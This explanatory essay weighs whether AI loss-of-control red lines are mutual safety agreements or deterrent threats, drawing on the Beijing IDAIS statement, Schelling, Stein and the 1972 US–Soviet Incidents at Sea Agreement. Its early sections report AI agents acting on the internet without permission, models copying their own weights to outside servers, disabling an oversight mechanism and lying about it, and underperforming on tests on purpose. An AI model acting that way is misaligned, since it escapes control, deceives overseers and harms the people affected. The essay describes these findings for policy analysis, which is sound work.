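# Are loss-of-control red lines for AI safety agreements or deterrent threats?

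## What is a loss-of-control red line?

A loss-of-control red line is a proposed ban on AI behaviour that could leave people unable to stop the system. Most proposals centre on AI systems copying themselves to other computers and running there without anyone's approval, or misleading the people who oversee them. Scientists from China and the West set out such red lines in Beijing in March 2024. In September 2025 a campaign with more than 200 prominent signatories asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026.

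In diplomacy, a red line usually carries a threat. One government tells another which act it will not tolerate and states or hints at how it will respond. Writers on AI governance mostly use the phrase to mean simply a prohibition, and often don't say who would punish a breach.

### Loss of control, replication and deception

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people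 lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so control that usually works but sometimes fails would count as lost. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions include failures of present-day systems, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. It proposes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

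A recent incident helps show where the threshold lies. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions) went onto the live internet and acted against real people and organisations without permission, and investigators counted 19 such actions. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so they could still stop the agents. If the agents had copied themselves to machines outside the institute's reach and kept working there, staff might have been unable to stop them.

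That further step is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human approval. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a full copy includes the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), the application code around them, and the software environment in which they run. In one laboratory study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers presented some code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when it had the chance. In February 2026 the report's experts still judged that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks of cloud-computing providers. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had described tests in which models copied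 themselves to other machines by breaking into them, which requires no identity check.

Keeping a copy of an AI system running takes money or stolen computing power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from mid-2026, cites projects whose agents earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation, but it judges current abilities insufficient for a full loss of control.

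Deceptive AI, in this debate, is AI that misleads its own developers, operators or regulators about what it can do or is doing. It does not include a chatbot that poses as a human to a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when the researchers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The term "deceptive" describes an AI system's outputs and their effects, whether or not the system has a mind.

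Red lines on replication and deception cover only part of the danger, because people could lose control without any AI system escaping or lying. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes how people may gradually hand over important decisions, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until nobody can effectively oversee the results.

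### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The list on *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also includes the Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research. No executive of a large American AI company signed.

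In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they proposed five lines:

- Replication or improvement. No AI system should be "able to" make copies of itself or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems whose abilities are similar to its own or greater.
- Power seeking. No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
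- Weapons. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception. No AI system should have the ability to mislead "its designers or regulators" consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

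The weapons red line is mainly about what people might do with AI. The red lines on replication, power and deception bear most directly on loss of control, and their wording is worth reading closely.

The replication line covers any system "able to" copy itself, even one that never has. This is strict but practical, because a developer can test for an ability before release, while the act itself may appear only afterward. The power-seeking line applies to actions, and the word "unduly" leaves much open to dispute.

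The words "approval and assistance" mean that human approval alone is not enough. A criminal who releases a self-copying AI program has approved of the copying, but the program still crosses the line because it needs no further help. Engineers who use an AI model to help build its successor supply both approval and assistance, so they do not cross it. The signatories did not say how much assistance is enough, and the question gets harder as the human share of the work shrinks. Experts at a closed meeting in London in December 2025 faced the same problem, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. They noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any threshold for self-improvement will look arbitrary.

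The deception line covers only AI systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other red lines, so one false answer to an engineer does not cross it. This narrow scope fits the line's purpose, which is to protect the tests that the other red lines depend on. If a model can hide its ability to copy itself, nobody knows whether it has crossed the replication line.

The day after the discussions, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the hosts' own account, records that the officials expressed enthusiasm. Neither the statement nor the officials' enthusiasm in a private meeting is binding. At an IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, scientists warned that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' control and had shown a tendency to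 do so. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and checks.

### The Global Call

Two months later, on 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The signatories warn that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and that meaningful human control will become harder to exert in the coming years. They urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

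The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates and 9 former heads of state or ministers. The campaign's site later listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed again, joined by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals. None of those companies is listed as a signatory organisation, though the Chinese developer Z.ai is.

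The Call does not list specific red lines. Its organisers offer only examples and want diplomats and scientists to settle the definitions. One example would prohibit systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. This wording omits the Beijing requirement of human assistance, so the criminal with a self-copying program might argue that the copying was authorised. Another example would prohibit any system that people cannot shut down immediately once they lose meaningful control over it.

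The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rival governments share a "common interest" in avoiding disasters that cross borders. By the end of 2026, they would have settled for a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement opening them. In September 2026, CeSIA and The Future Society were still urging governments to begin, according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

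### From the behaviour of systems to the conduct of states

Campaigners separate limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave. A ban on mass surveillance, for example, restricts the police, while a ban on self-replication restricts how a system is designed and has to hold even when a user asks for a copy. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, explains that governments usually enforce limits on use afterwards, through penalties, while limits on system behaviour may also need rules in advance, such as licences and certificates. Advance rules matter because a fine does little good once nobody can bring a system back under control.

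A behavioural limit also needs a testable definition. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes. Power seeking is harder to identify, because a system that gathers computing power for a harmless task may look much like one that gathers it for a harmful task. The essay proposes that regulators draw the boundary and developers prove that their systems stay inside it. It acknowledges that developers of today's large language models probably could not do so, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough.

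A treaty adds a further difficulty because its parties are governments, which can make promises only about their own conduct, such as what they will license, inspect and forbid. A government cannot sensibly promise that no AI system on its soil will ever copy itself, because the copying might happen through an error that no official knew about. So a pact has to turn "no AI system should be able to do X" into something like "no state lets a developer in its territory run a system that can do X without safeguard Y".

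For replication, X might be a system's ability, in an agreed test, to copy its own weights to an outside computer and start the copy. Y might be a rule that the developer must first show that staff can shut the system down, and then run it only on machines with no open internet connection. Each state would have to write the rule into domestic law and apply it to military and intelligence laboratories as well as private companies. It would also have to decide how to apply the rule to developers who rent computers abroad.

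The Beijing signatories asked governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to adopt domestic rules that match a global standard. Countries whose rules fell short in an international audit would lose access to global markets, which is a penalty, even if nobody in Beijing described it as a threat. The London experts discussed similarly practical restrictions, such as denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them or to large financial and cloud services. Regulators can order such steps, and companies can carry them out. The lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

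Translating a red line into a pact between states changes what counts as a breach. Under the Beijing wording, a system crosses the line if it is able to copy itself. Under a pact, a government commits the breach when it lets a company run such a system without the safeguard, even if nothing goes wrong. If a system escapes despite every agreed precaution, the result may be a disaster, but no state has broken the pact. Each side can then treat the other's accident as an accident, provided that both understand the limit in the same way.

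A loss-of-control red line could be a promise between parties who fear the same accident, as the United States and the Soviet Union feared collisions between their warships when they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Or it could be a warning to an opponent who would cross the line without the threat of punishment.

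## How does a safety agreement differ from a deterrent threat?

A deterrent threat restrains the other party, while a mutual safety agreement restrains everyone who signs it. A government that makes a threat assumes its opponent wants to do the forbidden thing and will do it unless the punishment outweighs the gain. A government that proposes a safety agreement assumes the other side fears the same accident, and it accepts limits on its own conduct in return for the same limits on the other side.

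The reasons for complying differ too. People obey a threat because somebody will hurt them if they don't, but they keep a safety agreement because the accident it is meant to prevent would hurt them even if nobody punished them for causing it. A threat has failed once the opponent crosses the line, while a safety agreement can survive an accident if the other side believes it was unintentional.

### How a threat works

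In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force. An army that storms a city uses brute force and needs nothing from the inhabitants. A general who threatens to shell the city unless it surrenders is using coercion, which works only if the inhabitants choose to give in. The threat therefore has to reach someone who understands it and controls the act in question. Schelling noted that a driver can claim the right of way at a crossroads by threatening a collision, but not against a vehicle with nobody at the wheel. Threats over AI red lines have a similar limit, because they have to address the government or company that might let a system escape, and a system may escape without anyone there deciding to allow it.

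A threat also needs a promise that the target can avoid punishment by complying. If the target doesn't believe that promise, it has no reason to comply. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a book on coercion, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps that make a threat more convincing tend to make the promise less convincing. In the 1970s and 1980s, South African leaders refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein stopped making concessions over Iraq's weapons programmes once he concluded that nothing he did would lift the sanctions.

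The same problem would arise if the United States threatened to withhold advanced chips from China unless Chinese laboratories respected a red line. It already restricts those chips for competitive reasons, so Chinese officials could expect the restrictions to stay even if their laboratories complied.

*When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers 2022), written while Russian troops massed near Ukraine, describes other ways public threats can go wrong. The adversary may ignore the threat, forcing the government that made it to carry it out or look weak. The threat may also provoke resistance or, if it is too aggressive, leave the adversary with little to gain by complying. Altman and Powers advised Washington to hold back its sanctions and make clear that they would be as heavy as possible if Russia invaded and as light as possible if it did not. Russia invaded three weeks later, while the heaviest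 sanctions were still in reserve. Even a carefully designed threat fails if the opponent wants its goal enough to accept the punishment.

Accidents make threats harder to use. In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling described a child told not to go in the water, who dips his feet, then stands up, then wades, without any one step being clearly forbidden. Governments probe each other's commitments in the same way and, if they meet resistance, pretend that the crossing was inadvertent or unauthorised. A government whose laboratory had built a self-copying system on purpose could say that the system had escaped, and its rival might struggle to show otherwise. Excusing accidents would leave the rival open to deliberate crossings, but punishing them would mean punishing people for something they were trying to avoid.

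Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, from "compellence", his word for threats that make an opponent act. Deterrence is easier because the threatening side can leave the first move to the opponent. Compellence often means starting the punishment and continuing it until the opponent gives way. The Beijing wording covers any system "able to" copy itself, and some models have already done so in tests, so developers would have to withdraw or confine models they already have. A government that tried to force them to do so would be practising compellence, even though a red line sounds like deterrence.

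### What enemies can agree on

Schelling also helped to found the theory of arms control, and in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) he and Morton Halperin treated the interest that potential enemies share as its essential feature. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, argues in game-theoretic terms that one side's loss in military preparations, or even in war, is not always the other's gain. Rivals can therefore cooperate to make war less likely, to limit it if it comes, or to reduce the cost and risk of preparing for it. In an essay reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) called this "military collaboration with potential enemies" and complained that the usual talk of disarmament had left it unexplored.

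Safety agreements and deterrent threats both depend on a shared interest, but they differ in where the damage comes from. Schelling wrote that any bargaining requires some common interest, "if only in the avoidance of mutual damage". The political scientist Arthur Stein, in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), calls an arrangement self-enforcing only if a party that departs from it suffers at once, and because of its own departure instead of the others' response. The convention of driving on one side of the road meets this test, but a trade deal that a government keeps for fear of retaliation does not, even if nobody ever retaliates.

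### Which agreements hold without enforcement

Stein sorted agreements by the problem they solve. In a dilemma of common interests, both sides prefer joint restraint to no restraint, but each would do better by cheating while the other complies. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Stein called the remedy collaboration, which requires the parties to define cheating, be able to detect it, and set up procedures for checking. He placed the US–Soviet agreements to limit strategic nuclear weapons in this class.

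In a dilemma of common aversions, the parties want to avoid some outcome and need only fit their choices together. When two cars reach a crossroads at the same moment, both drivers want to avoid a collision or a long wait, so any clear rule about who goes first will do. Stein called this coordination. His examples include a common railway gauge in Western Europe and the rule that air traffic control centres must always have English speakers on duty. A party that dislikes the convention would gain nothing by cheating secretly. It may defy the convention openly to push the others towards a different rule, though doing so harms itself somewhat. Stein expected coordination agreements to hold without inspectors or penalties.

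Stein expected much the same of the assurance game, in which both sides like joint restraint best but neither will hold back alone. One side may doubt the other and give up restraint first to avoid the worst result. Information solves this problem, as he showed in *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990), which reprints the article with slight changes. Some states will extradite criminals on an informal assurance that others will do the same. Others want a treaty first, but all the treaty adds is that assurance.

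The fact that everyone fears a disaster is not enough to put AI red lines in one of these gentler classes. Stein warned against inferring the class from a shared fear. Herders who share a pasture all dislike seeing it grazed bare, but each would find it worse to hold back his own animals while his neighbours' animals eat the grass. The shared pasture is therefore a dilemma of common interests, and it needs policing.

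Preferences can also change. For years, governments claimed whatever radio frequencies were free and mostly stayed out of each other's way. As the airwaves filled up, some newer states came to prefer a jammed signal to no signal, and they demanded a planned system instead. Stein found that if a government cares only about its lead over a rival, and not about how well it does itself, the two have no mutual interest on which to base an agreement.

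If two governments fear a loss of control over AI, wherever it happens, more than anything else, they may need little more than good information about each other. If each is even more afraid of holding back while its rival pulls ahead, they are in the herders' position and need a way to detect cheating.

### The safety argument, step by step

People who see loss-of-control red lines as safety agreements believe that governments are in the easier position. Their argument has four premises, and each raises separate questions.

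1. No government wants people to lose control of an AI system, whether its own or a rival's. A government might shrug at a rival's accident if the damage stayed abroad. Would a loss of control in one country harm the others?
2. A crossing would usually be an accident. Warships collide by mistake, but a state might build a self-copying or deceptive system on purpose if it had a use for one. Does the comparison with ships hold for AI systems? Does giving up self-replicating or deceptive AI cost a state power?
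3. Restraint is therefore mostly self-interested, so governments need little outside pressure. When does a state gain more from restraint than from crossing the line? Have states run catastrophic risks for an advantage before?
4. What is missing is assurance that the other side is being careful too. Could each side tell whether the other was keeping the agreement? Does a safety agreement need a threat behind it, such as a threat to sabotage a reckless AI project?

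The step from accidents to self-interest is the weakest, because a government that does not want to lose control may still accept some risk of it. A driver who speeds does not want a crash, but he thinks one unlikely and wants to arrive sooner. Similarly, a government could sincerely fear a loss of control and still let a laboratory run a poorly understood system, because it judged the risk small and the lead valuable. If the system then escaped, the escape would be the unintended result of a risk somebody had chosen to take.

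### "AI safety in parallel"

The most developed proposal along these lines is "AI safety in parallel", from Matt Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was writing in July 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May and their governments had agreed to hold talks on AI. Under his proposal, each government makes its own AI safer because it considers this essential to its national security, "regardless of what the other does". Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and he treats any that come as a bonus.

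Sheehan thinks the talks should spread useful safety methods, such as ways to test whether a model can deliberately evade its human operator. Sharing such tests is delicate, because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it. As an illustration, he suggests that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. The talks should also show each government what the other is doing, without requiring either to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take a danger seriously, the Americans can't just believe them, but a detailed conversation will often reveal whether the officials have thought hard about it and worked on safeguards.

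Sheehan rules out bargaining over safety. If Chinese officials offered more safety work in exchange for looser chip controls, he would want American officials to walk away, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Threats over safety wouldn't fit his plan either, because a government that takes precautions only to avoid a penalty has the same motive to do the minimum.

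The plan rests on two ideas that are in tension. The first is that each government would take precautions whatever its rival did. If so, neither would need to know what the other was doing, and Stein concludes that no joint arrangement is needed when each side's best course is the same whatever the other chooses. But Sheehan also expects leaders without information to assume that the other side is racing recklessly, and he hopes that knowing more will calm the race. More information can do this only if one side's caution depends partly on the other's.

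Both ideas may be right about different precautions. Testing a new model on a sealed network is a small burden and protects the laboratory that does it. Delaying a powerful model for six months could mean losing a lead, and a government might agree only if its rival waited too. Safety in parallel suits the less burdensome precautions well. But some red lines would keep developers from running systems they badly want to run, and for those, impressions formed in meetings give little assurance. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

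### Other versions of the argument

Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 with two colleagues from other policy groups to discuss loss of control. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, reported telling their hosts that AI poses "risks neither country can manage alone" and that common cause on those risks "is not a concession". They went further than Sheehan, who expects the most important decisions to be domestic. If neither country can manage the risks alone, good precautions at home are not enough, and each government has a stake in how the other's laboratories behave. They assert this dependence in their brief account of the trip but do not demonstrate it.

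Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao warned that a technical failure could look like an attack. If an AI system in one country launched a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, the other government might have little time to work out what had happened before it retaliated. Xiao proposed that agencies on both sides name emergency contact points as a first confidence-building measure. These contacts would matter even more if either government had threatened to punish red-line crossings, because a misreading could then trigger the punishment.

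Xiao thinks the most promising area for early cooperation is misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups, and lists malfunctions of advanced systems after it. Xiao also thinks that progress needs a minimum of mutual confidence, and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they talk. On Xiao's account, coercion over trade can weaken the assurance that a safety agreement relies on.

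*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) draws the sharpest contrast between coercion and safety rules. Charlie Andrade, an undergraduate at the University of Kansas, wrote the essay for a prize contest, and it appeared on China Focus, a blog based at the University of California, San Diego. Andrade borrows three conditions for successful economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The government applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have no easy substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept.

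In Andrade's account, American tariffs and export controls met none of them. Several American chipmakers earned more in China than at home. Importers moved their orders to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan, so China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024 while total imports kept rising. Washington also in effect asked China to accept lasting dependence in advanced technology.

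Andrade argues that the reverse is true of AI safety. Neither government gains from a catastrophic AI failure in the other's country, and the governments need to deal with only about two dozen leading laboratories, most of them close to the state. Andrade therefore recommends shared tests for dangerous abilities and a channel for reporting incidents that involve AI in military command systems, and argues that mutual vulnerability makes such a channel "self-enforcing".

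But Norris's conditions do not show that threats would fail here. Asking a government not to lose control of an AI system is a far smaller demand than asking it to give up its technological ambitions, so as far as proportion goes, a threat is more likely to work over AI safety than it was over trade.

"Self-enforcing" is also too strong a word by Stein's standard. It fits an agreed method of measurement, since a laboratory that uses its own method mostly makes its results harder to compare. But a duty to act on the results is not self-enforcing, because a laboratory might gain by releasing a model that failed the test. The reporting channel isn't either, because a government whose AI system caused an embarrassing accident might prefer to keep quiet, and would suffer for its silence only if someone else found out.

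## What did the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement do, and why did it last?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for American and Soviet warships and military aircraft that met on or over the high seas. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The two navies kept using it through the worst years of the later Cold War. Writers on security often cite it as a model confidence-building measure, an agreed step that lowers the chance of accidental conflict without limiting forces.

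Both governments feared that a collision could start a war, but each also wanted to watch and crowd the other's ships, which made collisions more likely. The negotiators had to work around both concerns.

### Collisions and close passes

In the 1950s the dangerous encounters mostly took place in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate radar stations, and Soviet forces shot some of them down. More than a hundred airmen died in those years, according to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, a history by the naval historian David Winkler. Satellites took over much of this surveillance from 1960.

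By then the Soviet Union was rebuilding its navy. It first used spy ships that looked like trawlers, which manoeuvred aggressively around American carriers to harass them and gather information. These ships were unarmed, so a crash with one was unlikely to lead to a battle. In the second half of the 1960s Soviet warships began doing the same.

Winkler's paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) describes how Soviet crews aimed weapons at American carriers that were launching aircraft or taking on supplies, fired flares, dazzled them with searchlights and steered dangerously close. Americans did much the same. Gorshkov complained that US warplanes shadowed Soviet cargo ships to intimidate them, and Soviet protests often concerned jets flying low overhead. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the US Navy in the early 1970s, had confronted a Soviet frigate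 in the Baltic in 1962 as captain of the USS Dewey. He called these encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken" and admitted that both sides played it.

On 10 May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan, and the next day a second Soviet destroyer hit the Walker. According to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, by the former navy lawyer Pedrozo (2012), the Walker had been trying to keep Soviet ships from disrupting flights from the carrier Hornet. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, proposed that Washington consider letting the Navy open fire when Soviet ships behaved this way.

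Ford's idea would have been a deterrent threat. President Johnson's administration instead invited the Soviet Union to talks on safety at sea. Winkler dates the invitation to 16 April 1968.

Less than six weeks later, on 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 reconnaissance aircraft made several very low passes near the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea. It stalled after the last pass, according to The Aviationist's *That Time A Soviet Tu-16 Badger Crashed Into The Sea* (2016), and crashed, killing everyone aboard. Moscow still did not accept the American offer of talks, which were meant to prevent this kind of accident.

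### Why Moscow agreed to talk

On 10 November 1970, Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet Foreign Ministry replied to Boris Klosson, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, that the Soviet side was ready. Klosson gave Washington two possible reasons for the timing. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier Ark Royal, killing Soviet sailors. Moscow and Washington had also been quarrelling over an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia. Winkler rejects the first explanation because no bureaucracy reacts overnight, and thinks the quarrel only provided a convenient moment.

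He lists five deeper motives, and two of them concern accidents. The Soviet Navy worried about its young captains, and it wanted to prevent needless damage and unintended fighting. The evidence about the captains comes from a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, where an American delegate, Captain Robert Congdon, met a Soviet commander so nervous that his hands shook. A senior Soviet officer took Congdon aside and explained that the navy had expanded so fast that it had given its new missile ships to men in their early thirties who knew the weapons, instead of retraining older officers from coastal craft. The navy was not sure that these men had the maturity or ship-handling skill. Congdon recalled this conversation two decades later, so the wording is his paraphrase.

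The other three motives had little to do with accidents. The Soviet Union wanted to protect its merchant fleet, which had grown from two million deadweight tons at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million by the early 1970s, and which Western navies could have preyed on. The Soviet Navy ranked low among the country's armed services, and a direct relationship with the US Navy would raise its standing at home. An agreement would also make the Soviet Union look like America's equal at sea, although its conventional naval forces were weaker.

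### The negotiations

American officials had their own interests to protect. Before the talks opened, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of the issues, with particular attention to military and intelligence factors.

The first round took place in Moscow in October 1971 and produced a provisional text that met the main American aims. It left out encounters between aircraft, which Warner, the head of the American delegation, had no authority to discuss. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, an aide to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, reported that the Soviets would withhold final approval until a second round had dealt with these encounters. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, favoured continuing the talks, but wanted a further study so that the American position would protect "our operational and intelligence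 interests". Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, ordered the study a week later. The final agreement covers aircraft approaching other aircraft, so the Soviets got at least part of what they had asked for.

The agreement did not specify how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed limits, but the Americans refused, partly because such limits would have hampered their intelligence gathering. Naval intelligence officers argued that the Soviets would gain from them, since American ships were open to visitors during hundreds of foreign port calls while Soviet ships were much harder to inspect. American officials also feared setting a precedent for the international negotiations on the law of the sea. Some American participants later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal was probably harmless and met a legitimate concern.

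The Soviets agreed to leave out specific distances on the understanding that they could raise the issue again, as the historian Richard Moss explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. They did so at later reviews, and in 2016 a retired Russian admiral was still complaining about the omission.

The second round, in Washington, ended days before President Nixon left for the Moscow summit in May 1972. An encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says the negotiations took only two nine-day sessions and credits their speed to the practical approach of the naval staff who conducted them. Nearly a dozen agreements were ready for signature at the summit, and the limits on nuclear missiles and missile defences got most of the attention.

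### What the two sides promised

The main provisions, as Pedrozo and the Federation of American Scientists set them out, are these:

- Collision rules (Article II). Captains must strictly observe the international rules for preventing collisions. Governments were negotiating a new version of those rules at the time, and it entered into force only in 1977.
- Ships (Article III). Ships operating close together must keep well clear of each other. They must not hinder the other side's formations, or ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Formations must not manoeuvre in busy shipping lanes.
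- Surveillance (Article III). A ship that is watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and must not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching.
- Harassment (Article III). Ships must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Signals (Article III). Ships within sight of each other must use agreed signals, including signals to show that submarines are exercising nearby.
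- Aircraft (Article IV). Pilots must use great caution near the other side's ships and aircraft. They must not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Notice (Article VI). Each side must give warning, as a rule three to five days ahead, of actions on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The two sides also agreed to share information about incidents through naval attachés, the officers who represent a navy at an embassy, and to meet every year to review how the agreement was working. The first review led to a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which both sides promised not to simulate attacks on each other's non-military ships.

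Some provisions are exact. For example, the US Navy manual that contains *Lifesaving signals* lists a code a warship could use to tell the other side it was towing survey equipment. Other provisions, such as the duty to keep "well clear", leave the judgement to the captain and can lead to arguments about whether he broke the rule.

The agreement placed no limit on the size, weapons or structure of either fleet, and both navies could go on following each other and collecting intelligence. It has no rules for encounters between submarines, because the United States insisted on leaving them out. It applies only on the high seas, not in territorial waters, and binds only the two countries' armed forces. It sets no penalty for a breach. A navy that thought the other had broken the rules could complain through the attaché and raise the matter again at the next review.

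### Did incidents fall?

According to an often-quoted figure, incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. Pedrozo gives this figure and cites a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral, about confrontation in the South China Sea. Pedrozo doesn't explain who counted the incidents, or whether a close pass counted the same as a collision. He cites the same article for the Walker collisions, which he dates to May 1968, a year too late. Incidents may well have fallen that steeply, but the figure is weak evidence that they did.

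More reliable sources describe a large drop in incidents but give no figure. John Lehman, the Navy Secretary under President Reagan, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Lehman was building up the American fleet to face the Soviet one and had no obvious reason to flatter Moscow. Winkler, who has studied the encounters in detail, also finds a substantial fall over the agreement's first decade.

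The agreement was probably not the only cause of the decline in incidents. Moss reports that Winkler attributes the incidents of the 1960s to the Soviet naval build-up and the Vietnam War, which brought American and Soviet ships close together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, and American-Soviet relations had already improved. Both changes would have reduced the number of incidents even without new rules.

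The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 was a better test of the agreement because it put the navies under pressure. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides, and no serious incident occurred between them. Pedrozo partly credits the agreement.

### The agreement under strain

The agreement also survived the collapse of friendly relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the American landing ship USS Harlan County went to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises, and Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking its rules eight times in just over two weeks. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May.

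M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against postponing the review. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* recounts his warning that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation. He also pointed out that the United States could use the review to seek redress for the violations. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. Its hosts were annoyed and kept reminding the Americans that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

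The reviews of the next few years were cordial, but the hospitality was modest. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979; in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a hardware store in Virginia. After the 1983 review, Lehman told reporters that when a new kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed its procedures after Soviet officers objected to the way American fighters closed in on their bombers.

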